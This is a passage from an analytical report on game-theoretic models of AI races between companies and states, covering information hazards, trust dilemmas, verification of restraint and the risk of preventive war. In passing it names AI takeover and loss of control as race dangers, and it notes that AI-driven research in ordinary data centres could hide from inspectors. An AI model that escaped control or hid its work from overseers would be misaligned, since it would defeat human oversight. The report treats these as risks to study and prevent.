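as long as μ is no more than en − e + 1. Above that, some teams are strong enough to take complete precautions, and the risk is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the winner's capability averages two-thirds and its safety is half of that, so the risk is 67%. At e = 0.5 it is 56%.

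If every team's capability is public, only the top two matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and s its safety. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will settle for second place as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the runner-up still gains nothing by overtaking it. That level is the leader's lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.25, and a lead of 0.4 allows 0.5.

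*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the runner-up's safety as 1 − e times the leader's. At e = 1, the runner-up drops every precaution and still loses. Its recklessness does no direct harm in this model, but it forces the leader to be reckless too.

The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is larger, some leads are big enough for complete precautions, and the risk is

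1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

With two teams and μ = 1, this gives a 67% chance of disaster at e = 1 and 42% at e = 0.5. At e = 0.5, the leader can take complete precautions if its lead is 0.5 or more, which happens in a quarter of races.

| Teams | μ | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
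| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows how strong any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information causes harm. A team that doesn't know its own strength chooses a moderate level of safety. Once teams learn their strengths, the weak ones take less care, and sometimes one of them wins because the others are also weak.

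Whether learning about rivals is also harmful depends on the model's parameters. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner can be very dangerous only if every team is weak, and the chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n as μ grows. When capabilities are public, even two excellent teams will cut corners on safety if they know they are almost equally capable, and the chance of such a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Public information is therefore more dangerous in the last two rows of the table, where ability matters a lot.

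At lower enmity, publishing every team's capability can instead reduce the risk, as in the second row, where it falls from 56% to 42%. A small lead is then enough to make the runner-up settle for second place, and a leader who can see its lead can take more precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recognise this, but in their abstract they say more simply that danger increases with what teams know. By their formulas, private and public information are equally dangerous at maximal enmity until μ exceeds 1, although they write that private information is safer.

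In 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought real developers were close to the model's no-information case, in which nobody knows how capable any team is. Organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build, so they couldn't judge their own capability. That is much less true now that forecasters put the gap between American and Chinese models at about seven months. Companies still keep their newest systems to themselves, so the present race probably lies somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases, both of which are less safe in the model than having no information.

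### More competitors

Adding teams always increases the risk when capabilities are public, because it makes a close finish more likely. It also increases the risk under complete ignorance, unless every team is already taking complete precautions. When capabilities are private and μ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams are reckless and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. At μ = 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

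Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in rare circumstances, and only if the new teams forgot what they knew about each other. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a similar result. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the model shows that when an industry's total resources are fixed, greater fragmentation shifts more of them towards speed.

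A merger could give a few people a decisive advantage, a drawback that the model leaves out. The model values any safe success by one's own team at 1, however that team then uses it.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the model for a race between two states but let the one with the lower score win sometimes. If a state's score is d above its rival's, it wins with probability

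1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a state with a score 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

Luck generally makes the race safer, since a state gains little by skimping on safety if the result is largely random. Luck also makes public information safer than private information unless m is high, though ignorance is still at least as safe as private information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information stops being safer than private information at about m = 6. States that know they are closely matched have the most to gain from a small advantage, so they are also the quickest to take more care when small advantages stop mattering.

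The information hazard is strongest in a race that is nearly over, or one in which everyone knows how to build the technology and a little extra effort reliably brings a little extra progress, so it doesn't justify secrecy in every race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive, meaning that extra effort brought progress more reliably. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results. Once the estimates narrowed, the American government spent heavily on the bomb and, in their account, gave safety less weight. The war also spread during those years, so growing enmity may explain much of the change.

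It isn't clear how decisive a race to superintelligence would be. If progress depends mainly on having more chips, effort should produce results fairly predictably. If it requires a new idea, a well-funded leader could lose to a lucky outsider. Developers who tell governments that superintelligence is close and that they know how to build it are in effect saying that the race is decisive, or that m is high. In the model, a state that believes this becomes less careful, even if the belief is false.

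### When the losers also build

Assuming a single winner makes the race look safer than it is. If the winner doesn't stop the others, they may switch on their own systems later, and each of those could cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. In the example with two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 and no information or luck, the risk is 50% when only the winner's precautions count. If both teams' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety of 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%.

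This is because half of the winner's safety now depends on what its rival did, so each side gains less by being careful. Public goods such as clean air have the same problem, since everyone enjoys them whether or not they help pay for them. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that giving the loser's precautions more weight made the race more dangerous under all three kinds of information.

### Unequal and extreme enmity

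The reasoning about overtaking still works if rivals don't dislike each other equally, and in that case the runner-up's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and wouldn't much mind losing, but the runner-up's enmity is 0.8. The leader can't raise its safety above 0.25 without risking being overtaken, the same limit it would face if its own enmity were also 0.8. A leading country that wants to be careful therefore has a selfish reason to make its victory less frightening to the country behind it.

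Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for states that differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. They assume democracies care more than autocracies, since democracies tend to try harder to avoid casualties in war. A democracy is then less cautious when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting.

The 2013 formulas extend easily to enmity above 1. When teams have no information about capabilities, safety keeps falling as enmity rises, and in the two-team example it drops from 0.5 at e = 1 to 0.25 at e = 2. When capabilities are public, nothing changes above e = 1, because the runner-up has already abandoned every precaution. A runner-up that hates its rival this much might turn to sabotage or war, but the model doesn't include those choices.

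The 2013 model can already represent the opposite extreme, in which a catastrophe is far worse than defeat, because a lower e expresses the same preference, as the conversion in the previous section shows. Roussel and colleagues present this preference as a departure from the model. The outcomes they find that the older model lacks must come from their other changes, such as making states choose between a full pause and a race with a fixed 15% risk.

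### Whether safety always costs speed

In the 2013 model, every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, objected that developers may have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work at all. Companies want AI that follows instructions, for example, because a system that ignores them is less useful as well as less safe. Teams would take such precautions however fierce the race was. If so, the model applies only to other precautions, such as a long delay to look for a danger that may not exist, and those may matter most for preventing loss of control.

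The model also assumes that complete precautions remove all risk. If even the most careful project had a 10% chance of disaster, every payoff would shrink by a tenth and the teams would make the same choices, because being more careful would not reduce this added risk. The 50% risk in the two-team example would become 55%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that in a race for AGI the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out when each side decides whether to rush.

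Better safety research can backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models "risk compensation", in which states respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a powerful weapon has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker version has a 2% chance, so cautious rivals use only the weaker one. If research cuts the powerful weapon's risk to 10%, they may switch to it, raising the danger from 2% to 10%. This can happen only while states are holding back. If they are already using the most dangerous version, making it safer reduces the danger.

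### When racers can wait or stop

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and then run the race to the end. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can instead wait until they understand a technology better, which changes the effect of a large lead. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state holds back unless it catches up, so a large lead is safer than a tie, much as in the 2013 model. But if enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model, this gamble could never do direct harm because the runner-up always lost.

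Some experimental evidence fits the idea of a desperate runner-up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people's unsafe choices followed their position in the race rather than the level of risk. A related game by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces, shows how corner-cutting can build up. In each round, a company can develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move one and a half. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds. The company in front wins the prize but may then suffer a setback, which is more likely the more unsafe rounds it has played. The unsafe choice earns more in every round, while the possible setback comes only at the end. Only the winner is hurt by the setback, so companies can be tempted to rush even when they can't push the risk onto others.

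*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they stop for good. The danger ends when both have stopped. If the risk is high compared with the extra profit, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the technology never goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. When firms learn this very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

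Faster news about whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help, however. If each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational and not the kind that never stops, faster news may lead it to wait and see before stopping itself. Both firms may then wait, when slower news would have led them to stop at once. With even faster news, stopping first becomes safe again.

Fudenberg and Koh's next model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to slow down, pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the best AI is ahead of the safety research. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of this kind. If it is high, firms hold back to let safety research catch up, and at intermediate levels of risk either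 can happen. Firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

The newer models seem to contradict the information hazard because they give information a different use. In the 2013 model, teams could use it only to judge how careful they could be and still compete. In the newer models, a firm can also use it to respond to what its rival does, so it can hold back on the condition that the rival does too. Publishing capabilities is therefore most likely to be dangerous when rivals are closely matched, hostile and unable to slow down together. If they can slow down together, each needs to know what the other is building.

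## Whether two fearful states must race

Governments also decide whether to race. Each of two rival governments faces four possible results: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. Anyone who calls a race inevitable is making a claim about how governments rank these results. People who want to race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which racing alone is best and holding back alone is worst.

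*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this ranking but sums up the argument for it: if we don't build AGI, somebody else will, and that would be worse. The post quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce and that "there is no pause button". Formal models support his view under some conditions but not others.

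### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, built a simple model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Despite the paper's title, the model can produce either ranking. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives a benefit A, while the other receives a benefit B from adopting what its rival has built.

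If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger of accidents, misuse and war, no matter who wins. The last two columns below use invented values: A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Own payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
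|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

Accelerating improves a country's chance of finishing first by 0.5 − x, whichever pace its rival has chosen. The improvement is worth

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

which is 2 in the example. If the rival is already accelerating, the danger exists anyway, so a country gains g by joining in and pays nothing extra. If the rival is holding back, a country that accelerates gains g but brings the cost c on both of them. When g is larger than c, accelerating is better in both cases and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

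Even in the trust dilemma, a country needs some confidence in its rival before it holds back. Restraint is the better choice if the probability that the rival holds back is above g/c. This threshold is two-thirds at c = 3 and one-fifth at c = 10. So a greater shared danger makes restraint possible and reduces the trust it requires.

The model assumes that both governments agree on all of these quantities, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. If one government believes that c is 3 and the other believes it is 1, the less worried government accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried one, expecting this, accelerates too. The less worried government therefore determines the result, so convincing only one superpower of the danger is not enough to prevent a race.

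Another assumption, that the second country to accelerate adds no danger, may make racing look better than it is. Two reckless projects could easily be more dangerous than one. If the second project increased the expected damage by more than g, a government should hold back even if it knew its rival was racing. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for later work. They also note that the follower may do better than the leader (B exceeds A), in which case neither country wants to hurry.

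### How timing changes the RAND result

A second version of the model has many rounds. In each round, AGI doesn't arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect ordinary returns from AI and choose again. Each country can now hold back until the other accelerates, after which both accelerate in every later round.

If the ordinary returns are the same at either pace, a country that cheats gets its advantage only if AGI arrives in that same round, which has a probability of 1 − p. But it has started a race that will cost it c whenever AGI does arrive. So restraint holds if

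c > (1 − p)g.

With g = 2 and c = 1, the countries race if they choose only once, but they can hold back if AGI is less than 50% likely to arrive in any given round.

A round is best thought of as the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. Suppose AGI has an even chance of arriving within a year. Restraint then requires c to be more than half of g if a government would need a year to notice that its rival had sped up, but only more than about 6% of g if it would need a month. This probably makes restraint look too easy, because a month of cheating leaves no lasting lead in the model, whereas a real cheater would keep whatever it had learned.

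The result also depends on ordinary returns during the wait. Abraham and colleagues point out that if each country must choose its pace permanently and can't respond to the other, a long wait favours restraint only if careful development pays better in the meantime. If a country earns more by accelerating while the other holds back, perhaps because the best model wins most of the customers, a long wait favours racing, since the extra profit comes in every round.

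In another RAND model, from Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), existential and systemic risks accumulate on the way to AGI. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think that anyone who has a reason to race is already in a trust dilemma, because the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny at home make even a race without a competitor much worse than mutual restraint. Their payoffs are only illustrative:

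| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

The table in their paper appears to have the 2 and the 0 swapped. If it is read in the usual order, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts their text.

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above 1/9. A government should hold back even if it thinks its rival is 85% likely to race.

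But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead, racing yields 9q + (1 − q), and restraint is better only when q is above 1/2. The countries are still in a trust dilemma, and mutual restraint is still worth ten times as much as mutual racing, but each now needs much more confidence in the other. The confidence required depends on how much a country loses by racing alone instead of joining in mutual restraint, and on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race together. Katzke and Futerman write that it falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, which isn't quite right, since that gap is 9 in both cases.

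Their own example of an American decision, in which the United States builds superintelligence at a 10% risk of losing control because China is 20% likely to build it otherwise, implies a far higher threshold. Building is worth 0.9 and mutual restraint is worth 1, so the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too. The example counts only the danger of losing control. The threshold falls from 90% to 11% only if war and tyranny at home would destroy most of the remaining value of winning. Only some people who fear China will believe this, and no government has published the values it assigns to these outcomes.

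Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two governments could trust each other simply by showing that they are rational. This seems too hopeful, because in a trust dilemma it is rational to race against a rival who is expected to race. A government can therefore be sure that its rival is rational and still not know whether it will race. More plausibly, they say that trust could build up as each side watches the other keep an agreement.

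### What Roussel and colleagues add

The model by Roussel and colleagues allows one country to be ahead. W is again the winner's advantage, and C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk. Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but it is temporary, and after both states have paused, someone still wins and does so safely.

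If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but somebody always wins in their model. In practice σ measures luck, and 1/σ plays the role that decisiveness, m, played in the previous section.

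A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). At σ = 0.1, that raises an even chance of winning to 82%.

For each state, let R be the probability that its rival wins when both make the same choice. The paper's appendix compares the payoffs and derives two thresholds. A state should answer a pause with a pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))R − 1,

and it should pause even against a rival that races if

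C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)R − 1.

For two equal states (R = 0.5), with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for C are 1.59 and 8.86. Both states race if C is below 1.59, and both pause without needing to trust each other if it is above 8.86. In between, they are in a trust dilemma. At C = 4, each gets 0.50 if both pause, 0.20 if it races alone, −0.18 if both race and −0.31 if it pauses alone. A state should then pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to do the same. At C = 2, it would need to be 79% sure.

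Equal states always race if their enmity, defined as W/(1 + C), is above about 0.39, and always pause if it is below about 0.10. In this model, equal states whose governments regard defeat as nearly as bad as extinction will therefore race. The case for a moratorium here depends on governments believing that extinction would be much worse than losing.

When one state has a large lead, it can be that only the laggard races. Suppose C = 2 and the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%, which is worth the added danger. The leader still has a 67% chance of a safe victory and would rather keep pausing than add to the danger by racing. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". With this lead, it occurs when C is between 0.97 and 3.66. Both states race below that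 range and pause above it.

### How far the result depends on the 15%

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure themselves after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction is often around 5%, and an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These surveys asked how likely AI is to turn out badly, but the model requires an estimate of how much *more* dangerous superintelligence would be if a state raced than if it paused first.

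The next table shows how the thresholds for two equal states move when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Mutual pause becomes possible at C = | Both pause regardless at C = |
|---|---|---|
| None (W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| More luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 5% risk from racing | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 30% risk from racing | 0.58 | 21.3 |

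At a 30% risk, the threshold for an unconditional pause more than doubles, even though one would expect a higher risk to make pausing more attractive. This happens because the model uses a single number for both the risk a state takes and the head start it gains. A state that takes a 30% risk therefore gets twice the head start of one that takes a 15% risk, so pausing alone against it is nearly hopeless. If the head start stays at 0.15 and only the risk rises to 30%, the thresholds fall to 0.29 and 3.06. With the same head start and a 5% risk, they rise to 6.77 and 32.1. So the existence of a trust dilemma is fairly robust, but its size depends on how much speed a state gains by being careless, which nobody has measured.

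Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move the world towards a moratorium. They point to open letters, polls, the AI safety summits that began in 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since. These are evidence of growing concern, but much of it is about how likely a disaster is, whereas C measures how bad one would be. Over the same years, governments may also have come to see the winner's advantage as larger, which makes racing more attractive. Roussel and colleagues present the four outcomes as possibilities and don't measure which one the world is in.

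### The case for keeping ahead

The best-known argument for an American lead is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He accepts that superintelligence is dangerous, and he values a lead partly because it gives the leader time to work on safety. He argues that if the United States finishes only a month or two ahead of China, it won't have time to stop when something looks wrong, but that a lead of one or two years would give it a reasonable margin to get the technology under control and stabilize the world afterwards.

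The example of two governments at the start of this report shows how much the difference could matter. Their risk was 20% if they went ahead at once and 2% after two more years of testing. If the risk falls by the same proportion every month, a leader that uses its lead for testing still faces a risk of about 18% after one month, 17% after two months and 6% after a year. With the seven-month American lead that forecasters estimated in August 2026, the risk would be about 10%. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports the same conclusion.

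Aschenbrenner also thinks a clear lead would make an agreement possible. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States could offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on who builds superintelligence. A rival that still expects to win has no reason to take such an offer. Not every part of his programme involves racing. He wants American laboratories to protect their secrets far better, which would lengthen the lead without making anyone work faster or less carefully.

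His argument doesn't require the United States to be reckless, and it can appeal to people who would like a moratorium but doubt that China would agree to one. If China would not agree, American restraint alone only shortens the US lead and leaves less time for testing.

### What the critics reply

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept most of these premises for the sake of argument but reject the conclusion. (Both philosophers also worked on the triple-risk paper with Rendall, and Dung co-wrote the moratorium model, so these sources are not independent.) They list five ways advanced AI could kill a hundred million people or do comparable harm: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical work on control directly addresses only the takeover. Preventing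 the others depends on laws, treaties and institutions, which a country can't speed up at will, and the secrecy that a race encourages weakens them.

They also doubt that a race leaves much room for safety research. Testing a system for dangerous abilities is of little use if the developer won't stop when the test finds some, for fear of falling behind. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing can answer that safety research needs advanced systems, so slowing AI also slows the research. But this argument only supports reaching a given level of AI sooner, not hurrying past it.

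Aschenbrenner's better answer is that a developer can stop only if it has time to spare, which a lead provides. This objection to racing is strong when the race is close and much weaker when one country is far ahead and willing to wait. Much therefore depends on whether racing produces a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it often won't, because followers can cheaply copy the leader's work or steal it. They add that an intelligence explosion fast enough to open a large gap would also be harder to control.

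Their most important reply, which they later repeated with Rendall, is that an American sprint could start a race that hadn't yet begun. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique published a month after his essay, similarly argues that he makes a dangerous world more likely by describing it. If racing gains the United States six months but prompts China to make up eight, the American lead shrinks by two months, leaving less time for safety.

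The payoff tables in their paper are less persuasive than the prose. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the danger, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a government with even the slightest doubt about its rival should race.

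The gap can easily be repaired by counting the risk that a country racing alone also loses control, which should arguably lower its payoff by another point, to 2. Restraint is then better whenever the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would strengthen their case, though they don't include this in the numbers. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. Many supporters of racing believe they are in that situation, so part of the disagreement is about what China would do rather than about game theory.

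In Perry World House's volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed more directly, arguing that accelerating AGI development could strengthen strategic stability. Greater clarity about what AI can do might calm governments that fear the unknown. But it could also show them that they are almost level, which is when the models in the previous section predict the least care.

Aschenbrenner's plan for negotiation is difficult because China would have to trust a country with a decisive advantage to keep its promises, and the United States would have the most leverage just when China had the most to fear. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his predictions, finds his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. It notes, for example, that the United States loosened export controls instead of tightening security as he had expected. Using a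 lead for safety requires a government that will guard the lead and later give it up, and so far there is little evidence of either.

A government could also aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States focus on avoiding disaster however fast AI advances, by making its own AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the models' terms, this makes coming second less bad, but it does little about the danger of a rival losing control of its system.

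### What verification has to achieve

Verification, or checking that a rival is keeping an agreement, isn't enough to end a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND example with c = 1, a country that is certain its rival is holding back still gains a point by accelerating, from 6 to 7. Restraint therefore requires enforcement, meaning a penalty for cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed two points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that enforcement for AGI would have to be very strong, and they found few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions. Verification can also help if it detects cheating early enough for the other country to catch up before AGI arrives, because the threat of an open race then serves as the penalty.

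In a trust dilemma, verification only has to lift each government's confidence above the threshold. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 30% likely to be holding back, and inspectors then find no secret project. If the inspectors would detect a secret project 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, the government's confidence should rise to 68%. That is enough if the threshold is 50%, as it is when racing alone is worth 9 in Katzke and Futerman's table, but not if it is 90%, as in their American example. To reach 90%, the inspectors would have to catch slightly more than 95% of secret projects. At the 11% threshold, the government wouldn't need inspectors. The rival needs the same assurance, so each government must also let itself be inspected.

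Inspections wouldn't prevent a race in the case of subversion, because the laggard wants to race even when it knows that the leader has paused. The laggard would need a better payoff from losing. In the example above, with C = 2 and a leader that would win 90% of the time, the laggard would pause if W fell below about 0.64, which means it would have to expect at least about 36% of the value of victory after losing safely. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of sharing the benefits, if the laggard believes the offer.

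An inspection thorough enough to reassure one government may reveal enough to endanger the other. A country may have to show which weapons it has to prove that it isn't building a forbidden one. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst for technologies that are widely used in both armies and economies and whose military and civilian uses look alike. AI in general fits that description, so Katzke and Futerman give up on a treaty covering all of it.

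They are more hopeful about a treaty confined to superintelligence. A project to build one would need enormous data centres, which satellites can already see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it doesn't exist. States could also keep the computers that train new AI separate from those that run military systems, so that inspectors could visit the first without learning about the second. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could supply further evidence. Because a race would be so dangerous, states might accept the loss of some secrets to prevent it.

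How well verification would work depends on what the states have agreed to. Satellites can count data centres, and inspectors might confirm that a very large training run had stopped. The restraint in the RAND model, where both countries keep developing AGI and promise only not to neglect safety, would be much harder to verify. An inspector would have to see how a laboratory divides its staff and computers between safety and progress, and how it responds to a worrying test result, which are among the things a laboratory most wants to hide.

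A halt could also become harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspectors would have more trouble if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. If AI systems do the research that leads to superintelligence, they may do it in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers, and an inspector outside the building couldn't tell the research from ordinary use.

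## Whether fear of losing could lead to sabotage or war

A government that fears it is losing, and can't see inside its rival's data centres, can hold back, race, or launch a preventive attack, which is an attack or act of sabotage meant to stop a rival before it gains a decisive advantage. The attack could be as small as a virus in a laboratory's computers or as large as a missile strike on the data centre.

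The usual explanation of preventive war begins with a shift in the balance of power. Suppose two states are quarrelling over something worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would do 20 worth of damage to each, so fighting is worth 30 to either. In two years one of them will have superintelligence, and the other's chance of winning will fall to 5%. Both would prefer a peaceful bargain in which the rising state keeps 60 and promises the other 40. But in two years the declining state will no longer be able to threaten war, and nothing will make the rising state keep its promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it may attack now, although both would have been better off with the bargain. James Fearon analysed this problem in a 1995 article on why rational states fight.

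Fear of losing could lead to sabotage or war even if the rising state has no bad intentions. An American president might sincerely promise never to use superintelligence against anyone, but could not bind the next president. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help states make binding commitments. That would help only if both sides came to trust such a system before one pulled far ahead.

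The attack also has to come before the rival builds superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give no decisive advantage if other states could still deter or defeat it afterward. So a state that believes in the advantage expects to lose its chance to attack. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stays limited. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

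### How much risk of war a government might accept

The measure of enmity introduced earlier can show when an attack looks better than losing. Let L be the value of leaving the rival alone, s the chance that an attack stops the rival's project, and w the chance that it leads to a ruinous war. A world without superintelligence is worth 1, and a ruinous war is worth 0, the same as an AI disaster. If the attack fails but the war stays limited, the government is back at L. Attacking is then worth

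(1 − w)(s + (1 − s)L),

which is more than L when

w < s(1 − L)/(s + (1 − s)L).

In the table, the rival's project carries a 10% risk of disaster except in the last row, where the risk is 50%. All the figures are invented.

| What the government believes | L | Highest acceptable risk of ruinous war if sabotage works half the time | If it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival certain to succeed in building, e = 0.9 | 0.09 | 83% | 50% |
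| Rival certain to succeed in building, e = 0.5 | 0.45 | 38% | 11% |
| Rival certain to succeed in building, e = 0.2 | 0.72 | 16% | 4% |
| Rival 20% likely to succeed in building, e = 0.9 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% |
| Rival certain to succeed in building, e = 0, but careless | 0.50 | 33% | 9% |

A very hostile government that is certain its rival will succeed would accept up to an 83% risk of ruinous war for an even chance of stopping it. If the government thinks the rival is only 20% likely to succeed, the limit falls to 10%. In the last row, the government doesn't mind who wins but thinks the leader has a 50% chance of losing control. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even allies would have reason to be gravely concerned in that case, though an ally could presumably try many other measures before sabotage.

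Beliefs are also central to the main study of the question, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash. It examines whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to a rival, using a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack. The newsletter Import AI sums up the answer of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It warns that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI might become could help leaders prepare for it, but could also give them a reason to attack.

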